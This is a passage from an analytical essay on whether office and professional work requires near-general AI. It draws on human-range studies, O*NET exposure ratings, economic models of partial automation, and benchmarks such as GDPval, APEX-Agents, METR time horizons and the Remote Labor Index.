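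| Chess | Beginner, 1957 | Above the best human rating, 2006 | About 49 |
| Go | Beginner, before 1987 | Best player, 2017 | Over 30 |
| StarCraft | Beginner, 1998 | Strong professional, 2018 | About 20 |
| Diagnosing eye disease | Just below experts, 1996 | Level with experts, 2016 | About 20 |
| Naming images | Untrained adult, 2012 | Trained annotator, 2015 | 3 |

Chess has the best record. Players' strength is measured in Elo points, which depend on results against other rated players, and a beginner has about 800. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts a program at that level in 1957, though the evidence is rather weak. Deep Blue won its match against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but the top computer rating did not pass the top human rating until 2006. Programs gained about 43 points a year from 1957 to 2006 and about 47 a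 year from 2006 to 2020, so they kept improving at a similar rate after passing the best people.

The dates for the other games are less exact. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) establishes only that programs were better than beginners by 1987. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* uses as its end date the year the program Chinook drew six games with the champion Marion Tinsley, who then withdrew because he was ill. For the video game StarCraft, Korzekwa (2020) labels the endpoint "superhuman", but the evidence is a win by DeepMind's AlphaStar over a professional ranked about 13th on that year's circuit. Scientific American reports that critics thought AlphaStar's demonstration matches were unfair. The comparison depends partly on whether the program may issue commands faster than human hands can.

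Image recognition is the exception, because AI crossed the human range in three years. The task is to name the contents of a photograph from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, with five guesses allowed. Five people tried it without training for AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), and their median score was 81%. The upper benchmark comes from two trained annotators, the better of whom got 5.1% wrong. Hardly anyone practises this task, so a talented person might do much better, and AI may have taken longer than three years to cross the full human range.

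The medical case covers only the top of what people can do. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* (Johnson, 2018), a study of software that detects eye damage from diabetes, gives the crossing time as about ten years, although the first and last systems it cites are twenty years apart. Lower thresholds are often hard to place because researchers test some programs only against experts, as *AI Performance on Human Tasks* notes.

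All six tasks involved narrow systems, and the last crossing ended in 2018. General-purpose models improve at many tasks at once and attract far more money, so the table alone is not a reliable forecast for office work.

### Is the human range narrow or wide?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, holds that the range of human intelligence is tiny. As AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* describes his view, the village idiot and Einstein are close together on a scale that also includes mice and machines far more intelligent than either man. Human brains are nearly identical compared with the brains of other animals, so getting from the village idiot to Einstein should take little engineering compared with getting to the village idiot. The gap looks big to us because we spend our lives comparing people with other people. AI might therefore take a long time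 to reach the bottom of the human range and then very little time to pass the top.

AI Impacts answers that people with nearly identical biological equipment can perform very differently. The fastest runners cover a mile about four times as fast as mediocre ones, and a 1957 study found that the top researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the bottom ones. Katja Grace's studies of chess, Go and draughts found that machines took decades to get from the bottom of the human range to the top. AI Impacts also questions whether the similarity of human brains implies that an AI would be easy to improve. Breaking a random part can make a machine much worse, but that doesn't mean anyone can easily make it better. If harmful mutations cause much of the variation between people, that variation is little evidence either way about how hard it is to improve an AI.

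The two sides are partly measuring different things. Yudkowsky's distance is how hard it is to design a mind, while Grace's evidence concerns performance and dates, and a small change in design could produce a large change in performance. The dates are mixed. Chess programs played at beginner level almost as soon as they could play, then took 49 years to pass the champions, which is the opposite of what Yudkowsky's view suggests. Image recognition programs took at least 14 years to match an untrained person and only three more to pass a trained one, as he would expect. Perhaps people differ little at skills that nearly everyone learns in childhood, such as recognising objects, and differ widely at skills that take years of study. The analyst's job includes both kinds, since she has to read invoices and decide what belongs on page one.

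The width of the range matters a lot for the timing reading. If it is narrow, AI will go from the newest analyst's level to the best one's within months, and a forecaster can ignore the difference. If it is wide, AI may match the newest analyst many years before the best one, so the date when AI can do the job depends on which analyst it is compared with. Grace's cases make a wide range more plausible for single skills, but they are much weaker evidence about a general-purpose model, whose makers can improve its reading, arithmetic and writing together.

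### What a percentile leaves out

Even an exact percentile can hide the errors that matter most. Doctors judge a screening test by its sensitivity, the share of diseased patients it catches, and its specificity, the share of healthy patients it clears. In Johnson's figures, ophthalmologists averaged 82% sensitivity and 95% specificity, and the 1996 program scored 88.4% and 83.5%. Among 1,000 patients of whom 100 have the disease, the average doctor would miss 18 cases and raise 45 false alarms, while the program would miss 12 and raise about 149. The program makes more than twice as many errors overall, but fewer of the kind that can lead to blindness. This comparison is rough because the figures come from different groups of patients. An office system could have the opposite fault, handling nearly every message better than a person would but making a serious error such as paying a forged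 invoice.

People also check each other's work. Suppose three doctors each judge 85% of cases correctly and make their mistakes independently. A majority vote of the three is right about 94% of the time, so an AI that is right 90% of the time is more accurate than each doctor but less accurate than the panel. Real colleagues share blind spots, so the gain is smaller. Likewise, the analyst's manager reads her report before it goes to the directors. A fair test would either have a manager review the AI's draft too or compare that draft with the analyst's unreviewed one.

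Comparisons across many jobs are difficult because nobody can do them all. The median adult can't translate a contract from Portuguese or prepare a multinational's tax return, and the median translator and the median tax accountant can each do only one of these. A system at the 20th percentile of every office profession would be a weak hire in each, but it would still have a wider range of skills than anyone who has ever lived. On the necessity reading, knowledge work requires near-general ability. If "near-general" means competent in every profession, the analyst doesn't have that ability herself, so it is hard to see why her job should require it.

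Finally, experts disagree when they grade work. Shen, Cucina and colleagues (2014), in *When Correcting for Unreliability of Job Performance Ratings*, defend .52 as the best estimate of how reliable such ratings are, where 1 would be perfect. At that level, almost half of the variation in one supervisor's ratings comes from the supervisor or from chance. Performance also shifts over time. In *The impact of job complexity and performance measurement on the temporal consistency* (2005), the estimated reliability from one period to another ranges from .83 for subjective measures in simple jobs to .50 for objective measures in complex ones. A narrow win for an AI over a professional therefore means little unless many graders have judged many pieces of work. Pooling experts' opinions reduces the noise, as researchers do for eye disease, but an AI graded against the pooled opinion loses marks when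 it correctly spots something the whole panel missed.

### Entry level and expert level

How strongly the rare-case argument supports the necessity reading depends on which worker sets the threshold. Suppose that the newest analyst recognises 20% of the 500 possible oddities and the best analyst recognises 90%. Engineers can match the newest analyst by preparing a narrow system for 100 oddities. If each has a 1-in-500 chance of happening in any month, ten years of the firm's records would contain about 107 different ones, which is enough to prepare the system. To match the best analyst, they would need to prepare it for 450, most of which have never happened at the firm. She handles those by reasoning from what she knows about tax, weather, customers and her colleagues, and a machine that did the same would need much of that breadth.

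On the necessity reading, then, writing the same report can be AGI-complete at expert level but not at entry level. A high threshold doesn't make a task AGI-complete by itself, since chess programs beat every human player without any breadth. AGI-completeness depends on whether the best people owe their lead to handling things that nobody could have listed beforehand. If they do, an employer who is content with the newest analyst's reports may be able to buy a machine that writes them long before anyone can build one to replace the best analyst.

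## From tasks to whole jobs

The sales report is one task in one analyst's job. To estimate how much work is at stake across an economy, researchers need a list of what everybody does, and most use the Occupational Information Network (O*NET), a US government database. For each occupation, O*NET lists the tasks that workers do, along with the skills, software and working conditions. By August 2026, it had information from workers and occupational experts for 912 occupations, according to O*NET's *What's New?* (2026).

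### How much work people can do at a computer

Dingel and Neiman's *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?* (2020) used O*NET's surveys to identify jobs that people could do entirely from home. They ruled out any occupation with an obvious obstacle, such as working outdoors every day or spending most of the time on foot. That left 37% of US jobs, which account for 46% of all wages. The share was 100% in computing, 88% in business and finance, and zero in food preparation. They call the 37% an upper bound because their rules don't exclude jobs that would merely be difficult to do from home, and so count 98% of teachers as able to work there.

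Epoch AI instead had the model GPT-4o judge O*NET's tasks one at a time, and it labelled 34% of them remote. But only 13% of occupations had all five of their most important tasks labelled remote. Epoch suspects the pandemic loosened people's standards for what they can do adequately from a distance. The figures also aren't directly comparable, because the 37% is a share of jobs, while the 13% is a share of occupations, regardless of how many people work in each.

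So knowledge work makes up about a third of American work, if all tasks count equally. Neither study addresses whether that third needs general ability, but they show that most jobs mix remote tasks with other kinds. An AI that could do every remote task and nothing else could do all five of the most important tasks in only about one occupation in eight.

### Exposure ratings

Other researchers rate how useful AI would be for each task. Such ratings go back to at least 2018, but the most widely cited are those Tyna Eloundou and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2023. According to *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026), people and GPT-4 rated a task as "exposed" if they judged that a tool based on a language model would at least halve the time a worker needs for it, with no loss of quality. By this measure, 80% of US workers have at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and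 19% have at least half.

These figures depend heavily on how much credit a task gets when the necessary software doesn't exist yet. In results from the later version in *Science*, reproduced by MIT (2024), human raters found that 1.8% of occupations have at least half their tasks exposed to a language model alone. The share rises to 17.8% with half credit for tasks that need extra software, and to 46.2% with full credit. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, argue that no data can settle how much credit is right. They had seven newer models re-rate all 18,796 combinations of occupation and task for a hypothetical 2026 system that can browse the web and use office software. Their main index shows fewer exposed workers than the 2023 ratings with half credit, but more with no credit.

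Ratings also depend on the rater. Lund and colleagues describe a replication in which three 2026 models applied the 2023 rubric and produced average ratings that differed 3.6-fold. The ratings differed most for supervisors and for jobs that mix mental and physical work. *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* (2025) found the most disagreement over administrative and clerical duties, so disagreement isn't limited to jobs that involve a lot of judgment.

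All these ratings are judgments about short descriptions. The rater reads "prepare adjusting journal entries" and imagines how it would go, whereas a benchmark of accounting work would have an AI prepare the entries. The rater also assumes that a person still works with the AI. AI might halve the time the analyst spends on her sales report by drafting the text while she phones the regional manager. The report would then count as exposed even if doing all of it required AGI. Exposure ratings are therefore not evidence for or against the equivalence and necessity readings. They are slightly relevant to the timing reading because they suggest where AI will help first.

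Records of what people use AI for avoid some of these problems. Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic linked work-related use of the company's model, Claude, to O*NET's tasks. Only 7.6% of the tasks that Mouchel and colleagues could match score above zero on the resulting measure. However, the measure automatically gives zero to any task with a low enough rating from 2023, which is about 44% of tasks according to *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026). It therefore misses any use of Claude for work that the raters thought was out of reach.

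*What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) asks whether developers could teach AI a task by reinforcement learning, in which a system practises and gets a score for each attempt. It compares its answers with the 2023 ratings, and an occupation can rank high on one measure and low on the other. The 2026 question is closer to whether AI could do the task alone, but the answers are still judgments about task descriptions.

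### Ten of an accountant's tasks

A task's description gives some idea of what would make it hard to automate. O*NET lists 29 tasks for accountants and auditors, and the table sorts ten of them by four questions. Does the work come in forms that nobody could list beforehand? Does it need knowledge that isn't in the instructions and files supplied with it? Could a firm redesign the process so that the hard part disappears? Can somebody check the result in much less time than it took to produce? The answers are rough judgments meant only as an illustration, and a practising accountant would probably change several.

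| Task | Open-ended inputs? | Knowledge not in the brief? | Could be redesigned? | Cheap to check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process invoices for payment | Rarely | Sometimes | Yes | Yes |
| Reconcile differences between accounts | Sometimes | Sometimes | Yes | Yes |
| Inspect cash and securities | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Prepare adjusting journal entries | Sometimes | Often | Partly | Partly |
| Prepare tax returns | Sometimes | Often | Partly | Partly |
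| Compare budgeted with actual costs | Sometimes | Often | Partly | Partly |
| Look for fraud, waste and weak controls | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
| Interview workers about how they record transactions | Yes | Yes | Hardly | No |
| Advise clients on pay, tax and estate plans | Yes | Yes | Hardly | No |
| Supervise audits and decide their scope | Yes | Yes | Hardly | No |

A narrow system could probably process most invoices by matching each one with an order and a delivery. Reconciling accounts is similar, because anyone can check whether the two totals agree. Inspecting cash isn't knowledge work, and a firm that stops handling cash no longer needs to do it.

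Journal entries, tax returns and budget comparisons depend more on context. An accountant closing the books for December has to estimate an electricity bill that hasn't arrived, so it helps to know that the factory ran a second shift. Software will accept an entry for the wrong amount as long as it balances. Likewise, checking the arithmetic on a tax return is much easier than spotting that the client forgot to mention a flat she rents out.

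The last four tasks are the best candidates for the necessity reading. A fraudster adapts to whatever the auditor checks. A person can investigate any fraud a system reports, but nobody can easily confirm that the system missed none. An estate plan may not be properly tested until the client dies. Deciding the scope of an audit means deciding what everyone else's tasks will be. But standard checklists cover part of this work, and the table doesn't show that any of it is AGI-complete.

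Managers look harder to replace. West Virginia University's *General and Operations Managers* lists O*NET's 15 tasks for them, five of which involve directing something, such as "administrative activities". A judge could grade a staff schedule, but directing a department mostly produces nothing to grade. The tasks also range from setting company policy to stocking shelves, because the occupation includes both operations directors and shop managers, so probably no manager does all of them.

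A paralegal's work looks easier to hand over to AI than an accountant's, because many of the 12 tasks in O*NET's *Paralegals and Legal Assistants* involve producing or organising documents for a lawyer, who would normally review them anyway. But paralegals also meet clients and ask witnesses to testify, and 75% of those surveyed have face-to-face discussions every day.

### Why doing most of the tasks isn't doing the job

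Suppose that closing a company's monthly books takes ten steps, and that any uncorrected mistake spoils the result. If an AI gets each step right 95% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it gets all ten right only about 60% of the time (0.95 to the power of ten). At 99% per step, it gets all ten right about 90% of the time. A firm might tolerate spoiled books one month in ten, but it would be unlikely to tolerate them four months in ten.

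The calculation is too pessimistic if the mistakes cluster. If all ten steps go wrong in the same few months, the AI could get the whole job right 95% of the time. Checking also helps, since a reviewer who catches and fixes four in five mistakes raises a step's accuracy from 95% to 99%. Even an accountant who gets each step right 98% of the time would have only an 82% chance of an error-free month if nobody checked her work.

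An AI system's low reliability can keep a person in the job, but it doesn't support the claim that the job needs near-general AI. A narrow system that got each step right 99.9% of the time would solve the problem.

Checking takes a person's time, so it also affects which steps a firm hands over. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models a job as a sequence of steps in which AI can do several in a row and a person checks only the last result. Suppose an AI reliably fetches an analyst's data and drafts her text, but gets the analysis in between wrong one time in four. If she does the analysis herself, she spends an hour and a half on it, an hour checking the data and another hour checking the draft, for a total of three and a half hours. If the AI does all three steps, she spends one hour checking the final draft, but one time in four she has to redo everything,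 which takes another six hours, so the average is two and a half hours. Handing over the analysis therefore saves her an hour on average, even though she is better at it than the AI.

The order of the tasks therefore matters, as well as how many of them AI can do. Demirer and colleagues found some evidence for this in records of how people use Claude. The steps that AI did were next to each other more often than expected by chance. Among workflows with the same share of exposed steps, people used AI for less of the work when those steps were scattered. In the model, better AI may also change very little until it is reliable enough to do a longer chain of steps, and then several steps move to AI at once. This gives some support for abrupt automation within a job, but not for many jobs reaching that point together.

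The work left to humans also limits how much faster a partly automated job can get. If AI instantly and perfectly does 90% of an accountant's work, measured in hours, the other 10% still takes her as long as before, so her output rises at most tenfold. The maximum is twofold if AI does half the work and a hundredfold if it does 99%. In the 90% case, if she has to spend nine hours checking every 90 hours' worth of AI work, then work that used to take her 100 hours takes 19, and her output rises only about fivefold. Economists use similar arithmetic in models of growth.

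The 90% has to be a share of hours, not of cases. Suppose 900 invoices take two minutes each and another 100 take 18 minutes each because something is wrong with them. A system that handles the 900 has automated 90% of the invoices but only half the work, so output can at most double. *The Last Human Gate* (2026) makes the same point, that a high success rate on routine cases doesn't show whether the remaining ones take an unusual amount of work.

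AI could put most people in a job out of work even if the job still needs a person. The economist Joshua Gans, in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, discusses a remark by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that if AI automates 90% of a job, everyone will do the other 10%. For accountants, that could happen if accounting becomes so cheap that clients want ten times as much of it. If clients want no more than before, one accountant can do the work of ten, and nine in ten would lose their jobs.

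### The O-ring argument

Automating some tasks can also change the value of the work that people still do. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, modelled production in which a mistake in any one task can reduce the value of the whole product. The name comes from the faulty seal that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, apply the idea to a worker who divides her time among several tasks. The value of her output depends on the quality of all her tasks multiplied together, so very good work on one task is worth little if she does another badly.

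Suppose an accountant spends four hours a day preparing accounts and four hours advising clients, and the quality of each task equals the hours she gives it. Her output is the product of the two qualities, 4 × 4 = 16. A machine then takes over the accounts at a quality of 6, and she spends all eight hours on advice. Output rises to 6 × 8 = 48. Each extra point of quality in her advice used to add 4 to output, and now adds 6. This is why the remaining human tasks can become more valuable and wages can rise after partial automation.

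Even a machine that does the accounts worse than she did, at a quality of 3, raises output to 24, because she has more time for advice and its quality rises to 8. Gans calls this the focus mechanism. It raises output only if the extra time improves her advice enough to make up for the worse accounts. If eight hours of advice are only slightly better than four, with a quality of 5 instead of 8, output is 3 × 5 = 15, which is less than before the firm used the machine. Each extra point of advice quality also adds less to output than it did when she kept the accounts. The remaining work reliably gains value only when the machine does its share at least as well as the person did.

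Which tasks a machine takes over also matters. The Digitalist Papers' *Beyond Job Displacement* (2026) argues that when automation removes an occupation's simpler tasks, the remaining work demands more expertise, so wages rise but less expert workers drop out. If a machine takes over invoices and reconciliations, the weakest accountant a firm still employs will be better than the weakest one today. An AI that only matches today's weakest employed accountant could therefore fall short of the new minimum.

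Once a job has only one human task left, that task may soon be automated too. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, from the economics newsletter aleximas, compares two ways of spending $10 million on automation. If the firm automates one task out of twenty, it still needs someone for the other nineteen, but if it automates the only task left, it saves the whole wage. So a job might look safer and better paid for years, then disappear quickly. The timing reading depends on whether the last tasks in different jobs are alike. If accountants, paralegals and managers all keep their jobs because AI is bad at noticing unexpected problems, one advance could put all three at risk at once. If the last task is different in each job, the job losses will be more spread out over time.

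### A job without an AGI-complete task

If developers built a good narrow system for each of the accountant's 29 tasks, none of those tasks would be AGI-complete on the necessity reading. The firm might still employ an accountant to catch the systems' mistakes and notice when a client's new warehouse creates work that isn't on the list. A researcher at Epoch AI expects something similar in his own job. He thinks that if AI learns to prepare good podcast questions, the hard part will become asking good follow-up questions during the recording.

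Eloundou and colleagues warned in 2023 that it was unclear whether occupations can be completely broken down into tasks, and that their analysis would largely fail if the breakdown misrepresented how people work. A job can therefore be hard to automate even if no single task in it is AGI-complete.

Whether the whole job is AGI-complete depends on why the firm still needs a person to do it. If the person is needed to correct a few errors in every hundred entries, better narrow systems could replace that person. But if noticing unexpected work takes a broad understanding of the client's business, the law and the people involved, the whole job may need near-general ability. Employment figures don't show which case applies, because the firm employs someone in both.

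## Tests on self-contained professional tasks

Since 2025, several groups have gone beyond exposure ratings and tested AI on the tasks themselves. They give the AI a complete brief, often with files attached, and judge the document, spreadsheet or drawing it produces.

If the analyst's monthly sales report were a test item, most of the investigation would already be done. The brief would include the ledger, a note that a clerk had booked one invoice twice, and an instruction to show returns on a separate line. The AI would only have to calculate the differences from forecast, explain them and write a readable report.

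The best-known test of this kind is OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). *APEX-Agents* (2026), from the expert marketplace Mercor, covers banking, consulting and law. *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses longer projects that often need specialised software. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) is based on short written answers to far more tasks.

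| Test | Number of tasks | Source of the tasks | Human standard | Graders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 1,320 in 44 occupations | Professionals' own work | A professional's finished work | Other professionals, comparing blind |
| APEX-Agents | 480 in three professions | Mercor's experts | No published human score | An AI model with a marking scheme |
| Agents' Last Exam | 1,490 in 55 fields | Projects that experts had completed | An expert's reference result | Mostly automatic checks |
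| Mertens and colleagues | 12,078 examples of 6,648 tasks | O*NET's task list | The grader's idea of an average worker | People with experience of the work |

### Matching experienced professionals

For GDPval, OpenAI chose occupations with mostly digital work and large total wages from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. The tasks would take a professional about seven hours on average, and the published scores come from 220 of them. Graders from the same occupation compare the AI's work with a professional's without being told which is which, and spend over an hour on each comparison.

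In the first results, from October 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 did best, winning or tying 47.6% of its comparisons. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5.2 then reached parity with the professionals. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 won or tied 84.9% in April 2026. Ties count in the AI's favour, so a model exactly as good as the professionals would score somewhat above 50%.

That is the newest official comparison with people. In October 2026, the news site EconoTimes pointed out that OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra without giving a GDPval score. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* still runs the tasks on new models, and Claude Opus 5.5 narrowly led it in November 2026, but it ranks models only against one another.

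GDPval compares models with professionals who had 14 years of experience on average, so a model that beats them most of the time would presumably also beat the median worker at these tasks. Two human graders agreed only 71% of the time, but their disagreements matter less when results are averaged over 220 tasks.

A bigger weakness is that a win rate counts a slightly dull report and a dangerous one as the same loss. When OpenAI had other professionals review the comparisons that GPT-5 lost, they most often rated its work acceptable but weaker than the human's. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including about 3% that were "catastrophic", a category that includes wrong diagnoses and recommending fraud. GPT-5 failed to win about six comparisons in ten, so up to 2% of all its deliverables may have been catastrophic, a rate that would get a human professional fired even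 if the rest of their work was good.

Somebody therefore has to check the work. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate that a professional needs 404 minutes to do an average task and 109 minutes to review an AI's attempt. If she lets GPT-5 try once and redoes the task herself whenever the result isn't good enough, she works only about 12% faster than alone. If 85% of the attempts were good enough, her average time would fall to about 170 minutes (109 for reviewing plus 15% of 404). She would then be more than twice as fast, but she would spend almost two-thirds of her time checking.

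### Longer projects and specialised software

APEX-Agents sets multi-hour tasks in simulated workspaces full of files. An AI model marks each deliverable against a list of criteria, according to *ShellBench* (2026), a paper on a different test. Claude Sonnet 5.5 leads the September 2026 leaderboard in Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* with 75.5%, and Claude Opus 5.5 leads the accounting version with 61.8%. Mercor shows no human score for either test, so these figures don't show whether 61.8% is better or worse than the weakest accountant a firm still employs would score.

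An average score also doesn't show how reliable a model is. A model could score 75.5% by always solving the same three-quarters of the tasks, and a firm could then learn which tasks to give it. Or it could have a 75.5% chance of solving each task on any attempt, and would then solve a given task eight times in a row only about 11% of the time. *APEX-Agents* therefore also measures success over eight repeated attempts.

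The projects in Agents' Last Exam originally took experts days or weeks. Most of the grading is automatic, and it can be harsh. For instance, if an AI writes instructions that would make a machine tool hit something, the task scores zero, however accurate the rest of the part would be.

In the first results, from June 2026, the best system, GPT-5.5 running in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, passed 24.0% of the public tasks. No system passed more than one of the 38 tasks in the hardest tier, and most passed none. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* later reported an overall score of 59.3% for the model of that name, but the two sets of figures aren't comparable, since Claude Fable 5 scores 48.7% in OpenAI's table and 22.0% in the original paper. OpenAI also doesn't split the score by tier, so it is unclear how much results on the hardest tasks have improved.

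These low pass rates don't necessarily support the necessity reading, on which the work needs near-general ability. Sun and colleagues sorted the failures of one system, Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, by cause. About three-quarters came from misunderstanding the task or choosing a poor approach, which they attribute mainly to missing specialist knowledge. The system tended to write a quick script where a professional would have used the trade's own software. A developer could fix that by training a model on the trade, without making it more general.

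Scores also depend heavily on the choice of tasks. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (November 2026) introduced a test of fields where they think the best AI will be worth most, including chip design, law and trading. The best model scored 12%, whereas GPT-5.5 scored 84.9% on GDPval. Neither score is an estimate of how much knowledge work AI can do.

GPT-5.5 usually matched or beat experienced professionals on GDPval, yet it passed at most one of the 38 hardest projects in Agents' Last Exam. Being able to do GDPval's tasks well didn't make it able to do those projects, which refutes the equivalence reading for GDPval's tasks. The results also show that GDPval's tasks don't need AGI, if AGI means matching professionals at most computer-based projects, including long ones. The necessity reading is harder to refute, because GPT-5.5 handles work from 44 occupations and a defender of that reading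 could call it near-general.

### How METR measures task length

METR compares AI with people by the length of the tasks it can do. Its original study used 170 tasks in research and software engineering, each with an estimate of how long a person needs. A model's *time horizon* is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that takes a person two hours, regardless of how long the model itself works.

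By this measure, the leading models of mid-2024 had horizons of 8 to 15 minutes, and the horizon was doubling every four to seven months. In February 2026, Epoch AI used five hours as an illustrative horizon and expected horizons to reach about a day by the end of the year.

Those figures are for work that a model can do mainly by writing text and code. For tasks that involve looking at a screen and clicking, the horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter, which would reduce a five-hour horizon to between 3 and 7.5 minutes. But Epoch AI adds that both horizons were growing at about the same rate, roughly two doublings a year. A gap of 40 to 100 times is five to seven doublings, so visual computer use was about three years behind.

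That gap matters for the timing reading, which predicts that most knowledge work will become automatable at about the same time. The work of a programmer who deals almost entirely in text and that of a clerk who clicks through four old databases could become automatable three years apart, even if the two jobs are equally difficult for people. The gap may have narrowed since. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a computer-use test that gives credit for partly finished tasks.

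### Steady gains or sudden jumps

A time horizon also leaves out how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Mertens and colleagues measured this for ordinary written work. They model the chance that an AI's answer is good enough as

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(α + β log₁₀ T)),

where T is the time a person would need. A higher α raises the chance at every length. β is normally negative, and the further it is below zero, the faster the chance drops as tasks get longer.

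If the curve is steep, a model nearly always succeeds on tasks much shorter than its horizon and nearly always fails on much longer ones. A modest improvement then turns failures into successes across a band of task lengths, which Mertens and colleagues call a "crashing wave". If the curve is flat, the same improvement slightly raises the success rate on tasks of every length, which they call a "rising tide".

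To find out which is closer to the truth, they took tasks from O*NET and used GPT-4 to remove those where AI would save less than 10% of a worker's time. Five of 41 models answered each example. People with experience of the work then rated the answers from 1 to 9, based on how a manager would judge them. A 7 means the answer just meets the minimum standard and the manager could use it without edits. An 8 means average human quality, and a 9 means better than that.

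The July 2026 version of the study has more than 60,000 ratings. Across all models, 60% of answers were at least minimally sufficient, 49.7% were at least average and 27% were superior. Depending on the human threshold used, the same answers could support the claim that AI does most of this work or only about a quarter of it.

The curve was fairly flat, with β at −0.27. A model that succeeds on 60% of tasks of one length would succeed on about 53% of tasks ten times as long. Using METR's data, Mertens and colleagues put β at −1.08, which would take the same model from 60% to about 34%.

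Newer models did better than older ones by a similar amount at every task length. On tasks that take a person an hour and a half, the leading models' success rate rose from about 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. In the first version of the study, which Mertens and colleagues released in March 2026 with about 17,000 ratings, success on three- to four-hour tasks rose from about 50% to 65% over the same period.

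A gain of that size on a flat curve looks enormous when converted into a time horizon. In the March figures, the length of task that models completed half the time went from three or four hours to a week. The researchers therefore prefer to track success rates.

Mertens and colleagues consider several explanations for why METR's curve is so much steeper. They find that two of these, METR's very short tasks and errors in their own estimates of task length, account for little of the difference. They think it is more likely that the kinds of task differ. METR's tasks mostly have definite right answers, and one wrong line can make a long program fail, whereas a manager may still be able to use a long memo with one weak paragraph.

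### What steady gains imply for timing

Even in law, the job family with the lowest success rate in the study, 49.8% of answers were usable without edits. This is evidence against the timing reading, because if a lot of written work could not be done before AGI, one might expect success on it to stay near zero for years and then jump. GPT-4's screening weakens this evidence, since it may have removed any knowledge work with near-zero success rates before the study began.

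Even if AI improves steadily, it could take over most tasks within a short period. If its success rates on all tasks rise together, most tasks could reach the standard employers want at around the same time.

In the study, the odds of a usable answer (successes per failure) rise by about 43% a year. That trend roughly implies that tasks ten times as long reach any given success rate only about nine months later. Law would reach a given rate a little over two years after installation and repair, the family with the highest success rate (69.0%). These small gaps fit the timing reading quite well.

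If employers need different success rates, their tolerance for errors would spread out the dates far more than the type of work does. Suppose one firm can check drafts easily and accepts 80%, while another needs 99% because a bad answer could lead to a lawsuit. Going from 80% to 99% means raising the odds from 4 successes per failure to 99, which would take almost nine years on the same trend. If the odds grew twice as fast, it would still take about four and a half years.

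This calculation extends a trend from models released up to the third quarter of 2025, and progress may not follow it. Mertens and colleagues similarly project that by 2030 AI will give minimally sufficient answers to most of their tasks 88% to 97% of the time. They consider this a fast scenario because growth in computing power may slow. Progress could also be faster than the trend, particularly if AI speeds up AI research.

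### What a complete brief leaves out

A test with a complete brief can show that a task, as written, doesn't need AGI, but it can't show this about the work of arriving at the brief. GDPval excludes tasks that involve a lot of unwritten knowledge, an employer's own software or communication between people, all of which the analyst relies on when she calls the touchy regional manager.

Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI tested part of this gap by cutting the briefs to 42% of their original length on average, leaving out details such as where to find figures in the files and how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse on the shorter briefs and had particular trouble working out the context. This is useful evidence because the underlying work stayed the same, but it doesn't show that finding context needs near-general ability, and newer models may be better at it. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is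 better than its predecessors at filling in routine missing details and asking about the important ones.

Real files also contain mistakes. According to *ShellBench*, AutomationBench plants misleading records in 600 business workflows across 47 simulated applications. GPT-6 Astra scored 41.4% on it, up from 18.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is rapid progress, but the model is still well short of reliable when records contain errors like an invoice booked twice.

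Complete briefs also remove the need to choose the task. Before writing the APEX-Agents tasks, Mercor asked 227 analysts, consultants and lawyers how they spend their time. They reported spending only 47% of it on the core activities of their jobs, and the rest on communications, meetings, administration, learning and unproductive time. Some of those meetings would disappear if AI did the core work, but in others people decide what work to do.

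Finally, a test ends when the grader gives a mark, but the analyst still has to answer for her report afterwards. Weeks later, a director may ask why she left out the exchange-rate effect, or a bank may rely on a figure that turns out to be wrong. Remembering and defending her choices takes ability, so it bears on the necessity reading. Legal responsibility does not, because a more capable AI can't remove a legal requirement that a qualified person sign the accounts. That person may keep the job long after AI can prepare them.

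## Tests on whole projects

The Remote Labor Index judges AI as a client would judge a freelancer hired to model a ring or edit a podcast, by whether the finished product is acceptable. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and the data company Scale AI launched the index in October 2025. Epoch AI has since run a similar test on its own employees' work, and the AI's results were less impressive.

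### How the Remote Labor Index works

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) built the *Remote Labor Index* from samples of past work they bought from experienced freelancers on Upwork, plus some projects from elsewhere. After discarding unsuitable projects, they had 240 in 23 fields, including architecture, animation, audio production, game development and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. Some very large projects raise the averages to 28.9 hours and $633.

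Each project consists of a written brief, the input files and the professional's deliverable. In one project, the client wants a 3D model and photorealistic pictures of their engagement ring with a differently cut stone. The AI gets the brief, a photograph and a table of measurements, and has to produce everything the client ordered.

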